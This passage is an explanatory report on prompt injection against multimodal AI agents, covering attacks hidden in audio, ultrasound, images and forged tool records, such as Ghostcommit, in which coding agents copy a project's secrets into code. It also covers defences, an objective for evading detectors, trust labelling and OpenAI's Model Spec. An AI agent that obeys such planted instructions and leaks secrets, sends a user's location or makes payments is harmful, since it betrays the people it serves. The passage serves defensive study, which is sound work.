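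The main experiment used 13 open models and ten target answers, such as a refusal to help, a false claim or a malicious link. The researchers tested each combination on 100 user requests not used to make the recording, for a total of 13,000 attempts. Averaged over the 13 models, the attack caused the intended behaviour in 84% to 94% of cases, depending on its type. Three language models judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

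Only three of the 13 models could use tools. On these, average success ranged from 96% for searching the web to 79% for reading the user's calendar and then sending an email. The lowest single result was 59%, on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

The attack weakened in long recordings. When the researchers altered only 15 seconds, its success rate against one small model fell from 97% in a one-minute clip to 58% in a ten-minute clip. Altering a longer stretch raised the rate to 89%.

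It is less clear how well people would notice the changes. The program disguises them as reverberation, the echo of a room, and the altered recordings score well on computed measures of sound quality. But Chen and colleagues compared them with a version of the original that already had an echo added, so the scores don't measure the effect of the echo itself, which a listener who knew the original might hear.

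The researchers also sent recordings to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI. They had made the recordings using open models closely related to two of the agents, and on those two the attack caused tool misuse in 58% and 65% of attempts. On the third, a larger Mistral agent with a different language model, it did so in 41%. These rates are for a favourable selection of recordings, because the researchers used only those that had already succeeded on the open models.

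Simple defences had little effect. Adding examples of attacks to the prompt lowered success by less than seven percentage points for most goals. When the model checked its own answer against the user's request, it caught 28% of attacks. A detector that measured how far the model's attention had shifted from the request to the recording caught 93%. Chen and colleagues then adapted the attack to the detector, which reduced detection to 69% and lowered the attack's success by no more than ten percentage points. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have.

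### AudioAgentSecurity: sound played over the user

Liu and colleagues assume a different attacker, who does not need to supply a file because he is near the user and plays sound into the room while she talks to an agent. He knows nothing about the model's internals, does not control her speech and cannot time his sound perfectly.

Their test set, AudioAgentSecurity, covers eight scenarios, including finance, smart homes and navigation. The researchers paired ordinary requests with malicious ones, converted both to synthetic speech and overlaid them in ten ways, which produced 2,160 samples. Some use sound above the range of human hearing, and others distort the speech until it resembles noise. The rest are audible but hard for the user to follow, for instance because they are in a foreign language.

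The samples were tested on 11 audio models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with more than 50 simulated tools. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer and tool calls showed that it had followed the malicious request, which another language model helped to judge. On average, attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 69.10%, and least often against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 26.95%. The average across all 11 models was 49%.

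Flash-Lite's low rate is not a sign of good security, because a model that often fails to follow the user will often fail to follow an attacker too. Without any attack, it carried out only 42% of users' requests correctly, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Liu and colleagues suggest that better audio perception makes models more sensitive to hidden speech, which would be the audio counterpart of image models that read small text well.

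The attacks also disrupted the user's own task. With the added sound, Gemini 3 Pro completed 41% of users' requests instead of 93%, and the average completion rate across all models fell from 76% to 25%. A user whose request goes unanswered has some reason to suspect a problem, though she may blame the noise.

The researchers repeated some tests with real loudspeakers and microphones. At a distance of half a metre, the average success rate fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device to 28% when it stood at a right angle. They then tried the attacks on a commercial phone with a built-in agent, the Doubao AI Smartphone, with 20 volunteers from their laboratory. Inaudible attacks succeeded in roughly 60% of trials, and few volunteers noticed them. However, producing the ultrasound required a signal generator, an amplifier and a special loudspeaker. In one case the phone's assistant texted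 the user's live location to the attacker.

### A defence that listens for a second voice

The defence by Liu and colleagues, called CADV, needs no stored voice samples. It separates the recording into a dominant track and a secondary one, and checks whether the secondary track is loud enough to matter. It then represents each voice as a vector and measures how similar the two vectors are. Finally, it transcribes the secondary track to see whether it contains meaningful speech. CADV blocks the input only if all three checks point to an attack.

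In its best case, CADV detected 96% of attacks. Its effect on success rates varied greatly with the kind of sound. The table gives averages over the 11 models for six of the ten methods.

| Added sound | Attack success without CADV | Attack success with CADV |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound that the microphone's hardware turns into speech | 82% | 34% |
| Other very high frequencies | 71% | 2% |
| Foreign language | 72% | 29% |
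| Dialect | 56% | 19% |
| Speech at a changed speed | 42% | 20% |
| Whisper | 6% | 1% |

The average attack success rate across all ten methods fell from 49% to about 14%. That is a large improvement, but attacks still work in about one attempt in seven, which is too often to let an agent make payments unsupervised. Liu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt by replaying or cloning the user's voice, and left that to future work. They expect such attackers to weaken the defence, because the two tracks would then sound like the same person.

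False alarms depend on how many people are talking. The researchers mixed harmless requests with background noise recorded in different places, testing 200 requests for each place. CADV wrongly blocked none with noise from a station and at most 1.5% with noise from traffic, a bus or a park. It blocked 14% with cafeteria noise and 35% with noise from a small meeting room where several people were talking. In these cases, CADV had correctly detected a second speaker but could not distinguish a bystander from an attacker.

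Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm in such cases, but acknowledge that this has a drawback. In the meeting room, the agent would interrupt the user for about one in three harmless requests. People who see so many needless warnings may start to approve requests without reading the warnings.

CADV would probably not help with the voicemail in the accounts example, because the criminal who leaves the message is the only speaker and there is no second voice to find. It would probably not help with an AudioHijack recording either, because the instruction is in small changes to the sound rather than in separate speech.

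### Sandboxed tests and deployed products

A sandbox shows which tool calls a model requests, but the software in a deployed product may require confirmation, limit the amount of a payment or withhold the tool. Liu and colleagues warn that their tool records do not prove that every real deployment would carry out the same action. Elsewhere they describe their results as realistic lower bounds, which is too strong because a product with good controls could be much safer than the sandbox.

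The other studies have similar gaps. Chen and colleagues tested the commercial agents through programming interfaces, using tool definitions they supplied themselves, and did not test phones, smart speakers or complete applications. Dorzhiev worked only in simulation, without the safety filters a provider might add. The phone experiment is closest to ordinary use, but it covered only one device and a small group of volunteers.

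A deployed product may also be more exposed than a sandbox. Chen and colleagues expect that on a phone or smart speaker, an injected instruction could reach other parts of the system and other companies' apps, which would widen the damage. An agent that listens all day gives an attacker many more chances than a single test. To find out how exposed its accounts assistant is, a company would have to test the finished product in the office where people use it, with its real microphone, permissions and confirmation steps.

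## How well do filters and model training stop hidden instructions?

Most defences against prompt injection try to detect a hostile instruction before the model reads it, or to make the model ignore it. A filter on the accounts assistant would inspect the scanned invoice and the voicemail and block anything suspicious. Markers would label the parts of the model's context that came from outside, and training would teach the model to give those parts less authority. Each defence lowers the attacker's chances, but none has stopped every attack in published tests. A filter can also fail completely if it inspects something different from what the model receives.

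### Filters on text

A text filter is usually a classifier, a model that scores how closely a passage resembles an injection. The developer trains it on examples of injections and ordinary text, then sets a threshold above which the application blocks the passage. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary text. Simpler filters search for fixed words and phrases, which an attacker can avoid by rewording. Other filters, such as DataFilter, try to delete the injected instruction and pass on the rest of the document.

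Invoices are difficult for all of these filters because nearly every invoice contains instructions to pay by a certain date, quote a reference number and use a certain account. A filter that blocked every instruction would block the department's ordinary post, while one that looked only for commands addressed to AI software would miss a polite request to use a new account. The hidden sixth problem in Howard's algebra quiz contained no command, yet both assistants solved it.

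To filter a scan or a voicemail, the application runs an extractor and passes the text to the filter. The filter can only be as reliable as the extractor, since it cannot check a faint line that the OCR software has missed.

Some pictures convey a command without containing any words. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes rows of simple pictures that models solved as rebuses, puzzles in which pictures stand for words. The company's security testers got models to turn these puzzles into short programs and commands that read or deleted a file. OCR software finds no characters in such pictures, so a keyword filter that checks its output has no text to search.

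The demonstrations show that a model can interpret such a puzzle, but they are weak evidence that it would follow an instruction hidden in one printed on an invoice. NVIDIA gives no success rates and describes no case in which the user had asked the model to do something else. The models were also doing what their makers trained them to do, since solving visual puzzles is a normal use of a model that reasons about pictures.

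### Filters on pictures and sound

A classifier can also examine the picture or recording itself. A developer might train one on clean and altered files so that it learns to detect the traces of pixel changes. Another approach is to watch the model for signs of an attack, as Chen and colleagues did with their attention-based detector. Liu and colleagues built a third kind of check, which looks for a second voice and does not depend on the wording of the request.

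These classifiers have a weakness that comes from the way attackers make altered files. A search program that already adjusts a picture to change the model's answer can adjust it to fool the classifier at the same time. The attacker adds one term to the search:

min over δ of L(model(prompt, x + δ), y\*) + λ · D(x + δ)

The first term is the same as in the earlier search for pixel changes. D is the classifier's suspicion score, and λ sets how much weight the search gives to avoiding detection. An attacker who cannot compute D directly may be able to estimate it by submitting files and seeing which ones the application blocks.

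The 93% detection rate that Chen and colleagues measured before they adapted their attack applies to attackers who don't know about the detector. A company that relies on a published or widely sold detector should expect attackers to learn about it before long.

A developer could filter pictures by asking a large multimodal model whether they contain instructions. Such a model can read small text and solve picture puzzles, so it would catch things that OCR misses. But the attacker's picture could also steer the filter, because a picture that steers one model sometimes steers another, as Ding and colleagues' pictures did.

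### Markers around untrusted content

Many applications put markers around outside material and tell the model that everything between them is data. The markers may be the role tags that separate messages or extra tags the developer adds around text from a scan. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, a model's internal activity mostly matched the style of a text rather than its tag, which is one reason to expect that markers will sometimes fail.

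Outsiders can also imitate the markers. Coding agents, which write and review software, wrap their tool calls and the results in tags. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who proposes malicious code and puts a fake tool call and result in its description. The agent appears to have already fetched the code and found it harmless, so it may accept the code without looking at it. The attack worked on three widely used agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

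This attack uses only typed text, but it shows a limit of any defence that looks for commands. The attacker gave the agent a false account of what had already happened, not an order, so training a model to refuse a stranger's orders doesn't address it. An attacker could do something similar with a scanned invoice by including a false printed note that the finance director had approved the new account.

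An application can remove fake markers from incoming text, or choose a new random marker for each session so that an outsider cannot copy it. Both steps make forgery harder, but neither forces the model to follow the real marker. A marker also needs a clear boundary between trusted and untrusted content, and a live microphone picking up several people does not provide one.

### Training a model to rank instructions

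Developers train models to follow the order of authority that the markers indicate. They build example conversations in which a lower-ranking source contradicts a higher one, such as a web page that tells the model to abandon the user's task, and reward the model for continuing the task. The training also needs examples in which outside text is harmless and useful, or the model may learn to ignore documents the user wants it to process.

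A model trained this way still relies on the application to give each piece of text the correct rank. *GitInject* (2026) examines AI agents in automated software pipelines on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. In one group of attacks, the application put an outsider's text into the prompt at the same level of trust as the user's own message. Even a model that ranked instructions perfectly would have treated that text as the user's. Comet made much the same mistake with the text in screenshots.

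*GitInject* reports that the most advanced models increasingly resist direct instructions arriving this way, but three of the five attacks in the group still worked on at least one pipeline. In one confirmed case, a reviewing agent built on Codex disclosed an access token, a kind of password for software. The same approach failed against agents built on Claude and Gemini. Models were also better at resisting requests for secrets that came in an issue, GitHub's form for reporting a problem, than those that came with a proposed code change. These text-only results suggest that a model's resistance depends partly on where in the workflow the text appears.

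For attacks through issues, *GitInject* recommends letting only a project's members and owners start the agent. Strangers could still report problems, but their reports alone would not start the agent. Ordinary software can check who is making the request without judging whether the text sounds malicious.

A model that has learned to resist written attacks may not resist attacks in images or audio. In audio, the results so far vary with the kind of attack. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues found that plainly spoken injections worked less often than written ones. The altered recordings in AudioHijack, however, worked in most attempts.

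### When the checker and the model receive different things

A filter can be very accurate on its own test set and still miss an attack because it never receives the content the model acts on. It may skip images, examine a copy at another resolution, or use a different extractor. Human reviewers have the same problem.

On GitHub, an agent can read text that a person cannot see. Programmers write issues and comments in Markdown, a plain-text format with formatting marks, and the site turns this into a web page where some of the original text can stay hidden. According to *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026), most agents receive the raw Markdown, including the hidden text. The screenshots that Chaikin and Kaul Sahib used against Comet exploited a similar difference between what a person can see and what the browser's text extraction can read.

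| Material | What the checker inspects | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub issue | The finished web page | The raw text, including parts hidden from the page |
| PDF with a text layer | The visible page | Words that need not appear on the page |
| Picture that the application shrinks | The full-size original | A smaller copy in which other words may become legible |
| Picture puzzle without words | An empty OCR result | Visual tokens that can convey a command |

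Better training of the filter would not help with any of the first three rows if the filter still inspects the same material. The developer has to give the filter the model's actual input. An application can decode and resize a picture once, save that copy and send it to both the filter and the model. If the model reads extracted text, the filter should read the identical string, not the output of a second OCR program. Saving one copy also prevents a simpler attack, in which someone replaces a harmless linked file after the filter downloads it but before the model does.

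This gives the filter and the model the same input, though they may still interpret it differently. A filter with one image encoder can miss a pattern that affects a model with another. Differences in input are much easier to remove than differences in interpretation, and a developer can test for them by putting a harmless line of text in every kind of file the agent accepts.

### Ghostcommit

In July 2026, two researchers used an attack they called Ghostcommit to show how much damage a skipped image can do. The attack targets software projects that use one AI system to review proposed changes and another to write code. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* identifies the researchers as Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City.

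The attacker submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project, containing an image with written instructions and a text file of coding conventions that refers to the image. Nothing happens when the project accepts the change. Later, a developer asks a coding agent to do an unrelated task. The agent reads the conventions, opens the image and follows its instructions to copy the project's passwords and access keys into the new code in disguised form. If the project is public, the attacker can collect them from the code.

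The researchers tried the attack on two AI reviewers, Cursor's Bugbot and CodeRabbit. Both flagged the malicious instruction as high severity when it was in plain text, according to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*, but neither flagged it when it was in the image. Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026) explains that CodeRabbit's default settings exclude image files of this type from review.

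Hyrax also describes a control test in which the researchers replaced the image's contents with an instruction to read the secrets and a plain statement that it was a malicious prompt injection. Both reviewers still passed it, so clever wording cannot explain the result. NSFOCUS likewise attributes the failure to the scope the tools' designers chose for a review, not to any inability of the models to read pictures.

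Human reviewers might not have helped much. A code review shows changed text line by line, but shows an image only as a changed file that the reviewer has to open separately. The ASSET researchers also examined 6,480 pull requests from the previous 90 days in 300 of the most active public projects, and found that 73% of the accepted ones had received no substantive review from a person or a program. Many pull requests come from a project's own members, so this figure may overstate how easily a stranger could get one accepted.

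### The same model in different tools

The researchers then compared coding agents, which consist of a language model and the software around it, often called a harness. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) explains that the harness determines which files to load, which conventions to trust and what guardrails to apply. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as the model, Cursor and Google's Antigravity leaked the secrets. In Claude Code, Sonnet read the same conventions but refused, responding that sending secrets out would be inappropriate.

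Hyrax reports that in ten runs of each combination, Cursor and Antigravity leaked the secrets every time with Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-5.5, while Claude Code refused every time with every model the researchers tried. Malwarebytes and NSFOCUS describe the same pattern but don't give counts. Hyrax sells a code-scanning product and is reporting someone else's experiment, so the 100% leak rate is less certain than the difference between the tools.

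The model's weights were the same, so training alone cannot explain the difference. The experiment does not show which part of the harness made Sonnet refuse, which a company would need to know to copy the protection. It could have been the instructions Claude Code gives the model, the way Claude Code presents a project's files, or a closer match between the tool and the conversations in Anthropic's training data.

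The results don't fully support NSFOCUS's conclusion that the security boundaries of the tools matter more than the training of the model. The choice of model changed the outcome in Antigravity, where Claude Opus first followed the instruction but then recognised the deception and deleted what it had written, while Sonnet leaked the secrets. Claude Code's refusals also don't show that it is safe in general, since it was one of the three agents that accepted a forged record of earlier tool calls.

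Some defences can work even when nothing recognises the hidden instruction. Malwarebytes recommends restricting an agent's access to secrets and monitoring for unusual attempts to read them, and Hyrax suggests replacing permanent passwords with ones that soon expire. NVIDIA recommends checking what a model is about to do before it runs code or opens files. Such monitoring is well suited to detecting Ghostcommit because an agent writing an ordinary feature has no reason to open the password file. It would work less well for the accounts assistant, which makes payments as part of its ordinary job. A fraudulent payment may look normal unless software outside the model also checks where the account number came from.

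### Results for images and sound

Published success rates for image and audio attacks come from very different tests. Some attacks only had to change an answer, while others had to make an agent use a tool or leak a secret. The table lists the test conditions beside the results and excludes the text-only attacks on coding agents.

| Test | Attempts and adaptation | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
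| Ghostcommit, image in a software project | Ten runs per combination, according to Hyrax, with no reported adaptation between runs | Those built into each coding tool | Every run in Cursor and Antigravity with three models; no run in Claude Code |
| Ding and colleagues, altered pictures meant to force a wrong answer | 100 questions per model; pictures made with public encoders | Those of the commercial models | 58% on GPT-5, 2% on Claude 4.5 |
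| Chen and colleagues, altered recordings meant to misuse tools | Only recordings that had already worked on open models | Those of three commercial voice agents, with tools that the researchers defined | 41% to 65% |
| Liu and colleagues, sound played over the user | 2,160 fixed samples per model, with no adaptation to the defence | None added, then a check for a second voice | 49% on average, then about 14% |

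None of these commercial tests let an attacker try the same target many times and learn from each failure. If a fixed attack succeeds in half of all attempts, the system is clearly vulnerable, and an adaptive attacker could do at least as well. But a fixed attack that succeeds in only 2% of attempts may have been a poor match for that model. Claude 4.5's low rate applies only to the pictures that Ding and colleagues made, which were not designed specifically for Claude. The companies have since released newer models, so these results may not hold for current products.

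DeepKeep (2026), which sells AI security products, claims that its InkJect attack used instructions hidden in images to make GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 take unauthorised actions. Its announcement gives no success rates.

### What a 1% success rate means over many attempts

Suppose a developer reports that an attack on its agent succeeds in 1% of attempts. A criminal who can send invoices at almost no cost will not stop after one. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

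P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p = 0.01 and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and more than 99% after 500. Reducing p to 0.001 delays the attacker, but 500 attempts still give a 39% chance of success. Even a failure rate this low can be far too high for software that pays bills.

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success and that one result does not affect the next. Real attempts may not fit these assumptions, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. Suppose the 1% is an average over many invoices, of which one in a hundred always works and the rest never do. The criminal could then resend a failed invoice any number of times without success. Dorzhiev's robot experiment came close to this situation because its runs were nearly identical.

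An attacker who changes the invoice after each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts, especially if the agent's replies show how close he came. But the company may notice the failed attempts and block the sender, leaving him fewer tries. A developer's figure is therefore hard to use without knowing the number of attempts, what the attacker could change between them, and which safeguards were on.

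By the same formula, a tool that leaks secrets in 26% of runs still has about a one-in-twenty chance of refusing ten times in a row. Claude Code's ten refusals per model therefore cannot by themselves rule out an unacceptably high leak rate.

Failures can also be correlated across companies. If a thousand accounts departments use the same model, harness and filter, an invoice that works against one will probably work against many of the others. An attacker can buy the same product, test invoices in private until one works, and send it to the real targets only once.

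## What trust label should extracted text carry?

Filters and training protect a model only if the filter or the model detects the hostile instruction, and in published tests it often goes undetected. A trust label depends on who could have written the content, so it doesn't require detecting an attack. Extracted text starts with no label, so the application has to assign one. That label should give the text no more trust than its source, because extraction doesn't change who wrote the content.

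### Deriving the rule

Content is trusted if the agent may follow instructions from everyone who could have written or altered it, and untrusted otherwise. For the scanned invoice, those people include the supplier, a criminal posing as the supplier, and anyone who could have altered the file in transit. The company has authorised none of them to instruct the agent, so the scan is untrusted.

The OCR software then reads the scan. Anyone who could change the words on the page could also change the words in the extracted text, so everyone who belongs to the scan's set belongs to the text's set as well. The software removes nobody. When a program computes new content z from x and y, the sets combine:

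W(z) = W(x) ∪ W(y)

The combined set is inside A only if both original sets are, so a single untrusted input makes the output untrusted.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* expresses this with two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, and writes the order as T ⊑ U. An output takes the join of its inputs' labels:

ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y

Here ℓ stands for a label, and the join, ⊔, picks the less trusted of the two. T ⊔ T is T, and every other combination is U. For an extractor, the formula becomes

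ℓ(text) = ℓ(source) ⊔ ℓ(extractor) ⊔ ℓ(prompt)

The extractor has its own term because whoever runs it can return any text. A company can reasonably trust OCR software it runs itself, and it may decide to trust an outside service under contract. A free online converter that nobody has checked is untrusted, and so is the text it returns, even if the employee gave it her own letter.

The last term matters for extractors that accept a prompt. Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR, for example, accepts earlier context and words to listen for. If the application fills that context with an email from a supplier, the supplier can influence the transcript of somebody else's speech. The application can leave the term out if the extractor takes no prompt.

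The idea is about fifty years old. In a 1976 paper on secure information flow, Dorothy Denning arranged security classes in a lattice, an order in which any two classes have a least upper bound. She gave the result of a computation the least upper bound of its inputs' classes. Denning was mainly concerned with secrecy, while Kenneth Biba's 1977 report for the US Air Force dealt with integrity, or whether less reliable data can corrupt more reliable data. One of Biba's policies, the low-water mark, lowers a program to the integrity level of any less trusted data it reads. Biba put the most trusted level at the top of his order, so his policy takes a minimum where the formula above takes a join, but the result is the same.

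The formula counts every input, even if the output takes nothing from it, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* calls a conservative over-approximation. Software can easily record which inputs a program received, but it can rarely prove that one of them had no effect.

Text extracted from a scan deserves no better trust label than the scan itself, because a stranger still chose the words. OCR probably removes wordless pixel changes, but it preserves a written request to pay into a new account. Converting an instruction to text can even make it more effective, as Zhang, Baroian and colleagues found with plain speech. An extractor is still worth using because it lets fewer kinds of attack through.

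### Labels in the accounts example

Suppose the company runs its own OCR software and transcriber, and trusts both. To help the transcriber recognise names, the company gives it a list of suppliers that its own staff maintain. The employee asks the agent to process the invoice, check the voicemail and summarise what the supplier wants.

| Content | What went into it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's typed request | Her own words, sent from her logged-in account | Trusted |
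| Scanned invoice | The supplier's words, or those of anyone who forged or altered it | Untrusted |
| Text extracted from the invoice | The scan (untrusted) and the OCR software (trusted) | Untrusted |
| Voicemail recording | The words of a caller whom nobody has identified | Untrusted |
| Transcript of the voicemail | The recording (untrusted), the transcriber (trusted) and the list of suppliers (trusted) | Untrusted |
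| Agent's summary | The request (trusted), the invoice text (untrusted) and the transcript (untrusted) | Untrusted |

The summary is the easiest of these to mislabel because the employee asked for it, the company's own agent wrote it, and it probably reads like a memo from a colleague. But a sentence in it such as "The supplier has moved to a new bank" comes from the invoice or the caller. A second agent that treats the summary as the first agent's own instruction could make the payment.

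Agreement between the invoice and the voicemail doesn't improve the label, because U ⊔ U is still U. A criminal who forged the invoice could also have left the voicemail, so finding the same new account number in both doesn't show that the change is genuine, though it may persuade an employee that it is.

Under the formula, a value looked up in trusted records is untrusted if the search term came from untrusted text. For example, the agent might take the supplier's name from the invoice and find that supplier's account number in the company's records. No outsider could have written the number, but the sender of the invoice could choose which existing supplier the agent looked up. A single two-level label cannot express that the number is reliable but the choice of supplier is not, so a developer who needs that distinction has to label the two separately.

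### Labels that rise by accident

A company may raise a label on purpose, through the recorded decision called endorsement. A label can also rise by accident, when code assigns it based on something other than who could have written the content.

The label on extracted text should depend on the file the extractor received, which may be the employee's own letter in one call and a stranger's invoice in the next. A developer might instead trust everything the OCR tool returns because the company's programmers wrote and tested the tool. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* assumes that the tools' own code is trusted, but allows for injections in the data sources. A fixed label can be right for a tool that only returns the company's holiday calendar.

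The code might instead look at who uploaded the file. An employee who uploads an invoice has chosen to have it processed, but she didn't write it, and if she uploaded a folder of 40 invoices she probably hasn't read it either. In its October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI asks its models to consider how much the user is likely to control and know about such material. It treats an instruction file in the user's current project folder as more trustworthy than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and gives a random web page no trust. Ordinary software could apply a similar test using facts it has, such as whether a file first reached the company as an attachment from outside.

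A third possibility is that the code looks at the role of the message that holds the text. Developers often put extracted text into a user message, as Dorzhiev did with the transcripts in his robot experiment, partly because of how the role was defined. The April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) used the user role both for what people type and as a "catch-all" for other data meant for the model. A user message may therefore contain words that no user has seen. If the application treats the role as proof of authorship, it gives the stranger's request the employee's authority as soon as the developer's code pastes it in.

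Storing extracted text can also give it the wrong trust label. An agent might copy a line from an invoice into the notes on a supplier's record. A month later, another agent reads the note from the company's database, which a developer has marked as trusted because only staff and internal software can write to it. The second agent therefore receives a stranger's words labelled as trusted. To prevent this, the application has to store the original label alongside the text, which requires a database field for it. Translation, reformatting and summarising need the same care because each produces new text that software has to label.

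### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI sets much the same default for its models. Its October 2025 *Model Spec* defines a chain of command with six levels of authority. The document's own root rules rank highest, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then by guidelines, which are weak defaults. The lowest level, "No Authority", covers tool messages, the assistant's own earlier messages, quoted text and multimodal data such as images and audio. A separate root rule adds file attachments to this list. The model must treat any instructions in this material as information.

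These rules agree with the table's labels for the accounts example, in which no item has authority of its own. The scan and recording are multimodal data or attachments, the extracted text and transcript are tool outputs, and the summary is an assistant message.

However, the agreement depends on how the developer formats the text. Under the chain of command, an instruction in unquoted plain text has the authority of the message that contains it, so a developer who pastes an OCR result into a user message without quotation marks formally gives it the user's authority. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put untrusted text in a dedicated block where one is available, and otherwise in a structured format such as JSON. It also asks the model to guess where unmarked text from another source begins and ends, and to treat that text as quoted, but warns that distinguishing injected instructions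 from the developer's own can be extremely difficult.

The *Model Spec* also lets people delegate authority to material that otherwise has none. In one example from OpenAI, a developer gives a shop's assistant a customer's written preferences and asks it to use them only for style. The customer wants a thank-you at the end of every reply and any shipping discount he asks for. The model should thank him but refuse free shipping, because the developer delegated authority over tone but not prices.

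Delegation can be implicit. For example, a programmer who asks a coding agent for a new feature normally expects it to follow the project's instruction files. OpenAI asks the model to follow tool instructions that are clearly intended and low in risk, ignore those clearly unrelated to the task, and ask the user when an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects. In the remaining cases, the model should make its best guess and prominently tell the user that it has done so. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's guidance was stricter and required a higher-level instruction to delegate authority explicitly. The later wording suits coding agents better, but it makes authority depend on the model's judgement, which an attacker can try to influence.

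The invoice's request to change bank accounts might be intended but could do serious damage, so the model should ask the user about it. It should also ask when trusted material has changed. In another example from OpenAI, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company's internal wiki, but an intruder has added an instruction to disable two-factor authentication. The model should question that instruction.

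OpenAI has since replaced this text with a version dated 29 October 2026 and organised around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists an update to the chain of command among the changes. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with an earlier one and judged that the hierarchy "remains fundamentally unchanged". The October 2025 position on images, attachments and tool outputs therefore probably still holds in substance, but developers should check the current wording before relying on it.

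Several of the changes are relevant to extracted text. Mowshowitz reports that manipulation by third parties is now one of three named sources of risk. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a new section covers how models should handle memories, earlier conversations and context from tools, all of which can carry a stranger's words into a later task. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example very close to the accounts assistant, in which the model may pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but the bank details can still be a reason to stop.

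Another change may weaken the protection a little. The principle that the model should control and communicate side effects used to be a root rule. Mowshowitz notes that it is now a user-level rule, so users can explicitly override it. An employee tired of questions could tell the agent to stop asking, which might remove a check on a stranger's request as well as on her own.

None of this is a trust label that software can enforce. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the *Model Spec* usually aims for behaviour up to three months ahead, and that it covers the model, not the whole product. Training can lag behind the text and can never cover every situation. A company can use the *Model Spec* to predict what a well-behaved model will do with an invoice, but it still needs its own software to record that the invoice came from outside.

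### Hard cases

An employee photographs her own handwritten list of payments and asks the agent to make them. Under the labelling rule, the photo can be trusted because she wrote the list and has the right to order payments. But the image doesn't prove who wrote the list, and it may also show a supplier's letter lying on the same desk. If she took the photo inside the company's app, the software can confirm that the image came from her phone, but not who wrote the text in it.

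The safer default is to treat the photo as untrusted and rely on her typed request for the authority to act on it. Under OpenAI's scheme, "Pay the four items on my list" delegates authority to the list, and the application can show her the extracted items before it pays them. She would then notice a fifth payment added by the letter on the desk.

If a logged-in user's typed request is trusted, the same request should be trusted when she speaks it. A voice agent that gave her spoken requests no authority would be useless. Read literally, the October 2025 *Model Spec* gives them none by default, because speech that reaches the model as audio is multimodal data. OpenAI presumably doesn't intend that, since people use ChatGPT by talking to it.

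Logging in shows who opened the session, but the microphone also picks up the radio and the colleague at the next desk. Requiring the user to hold down a button while speaking makes it less likely that other voices are picked up, but does not rule it out. An application might therefore trust a spoken request to read out a balance but require a tap on the screen for a payment, because sound from a radio cannot produce a tap.

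Every speaker on a recording is a possible author of its transcript. If the finance director and a supplier talk in the same meeting, the recording as a whole and its transcript are untrusted, even though the director is allowed to give the agent instructions. More precise labels are possible if the meeting software records each participant on a separate track tied to a logged-in account. The director's track could then be trusted, provided that the director's microphone doesn't pick up the supplier's voice from the loudspeaker. Speaker names that a program adds to a mixed recording afterwards are weaker evidence, because they are inferred from the sound and an error could give the supplier's sentence the director's label.

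When an outside party returns a form, every field in it is untrusted, including those the company filled in. Suppose the company sends a supplier a PDF with the purchase order number and the agreed price already filled in, and the supplier adds the delivery date and a bank account. The supplier could have changed the price or rebuilt the form from scratch, so the agent should take the agreed price from the company's own copy of the order.

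If a web form accepts only the date and the account number from the supplier, and the company's server keeps its own fields, the software can label each field separately because the supplier cannot write the price. If the application then joins the fields into a single paragraph for the model, the whole paragraph is untrusted. Structured formats help keep the fields apart, but the software has to escape special characters, as OpenAI points out for JSON and XML. Otherwise, a supplier could type a character that ends their own field and starts what looks like another.

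### Why the source's label is an upper limit

Extracted text can deserve less trust than its source, because extractors get words wrong and sometimes add words that aren't in the source. In the notation above, ℓ(source) ⊑ ℓ(text), which means the text can never be trusted more than its source.

Small OCR error rates add up over the length of an account number or a payment amount. Suppose an OCR program reads each character correctly 99.5% of the time and its errors are independent. A German IBAN (international bank account number) has 22 characters, so the program would misread at least one character in about 10% of them (1 − 0.995²²). IBANs include check digits that catch most misreadings. A six-digit amount of money would be wrong about 3% of the time, with no check digits to reveal the error.

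If the source is the employee's own list, the formula can label the misread amount as trusted even though she never wrote it. An invented instruction would be worse. An extractor built on a language model could add a sentence without any attacker, as the *SpeechMapper* measurement suggests, and the agent would have no sign that the sentence wasn't hers.

The company could treat such an extractor as untrusted, which would make all its output untrusted too. Alternatively, it could keep the trusted label and ask the employee to confirm the amounts and account numbers before the agent uses them. Confirmation is more practical for a list of four payments than for a long dictated report, which she would probably approve without reading closely.

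Accurate extraction is not a reason to raise the text's trust label. Many OCR programs return a confidence score with each word, but the score only estimates whether the program read the word correctly. If a criminal puts their account number in an image, a score of 99.9% means that the agent very probably read that number correctly, and a payment to it would still go to the criminal.

### The native route

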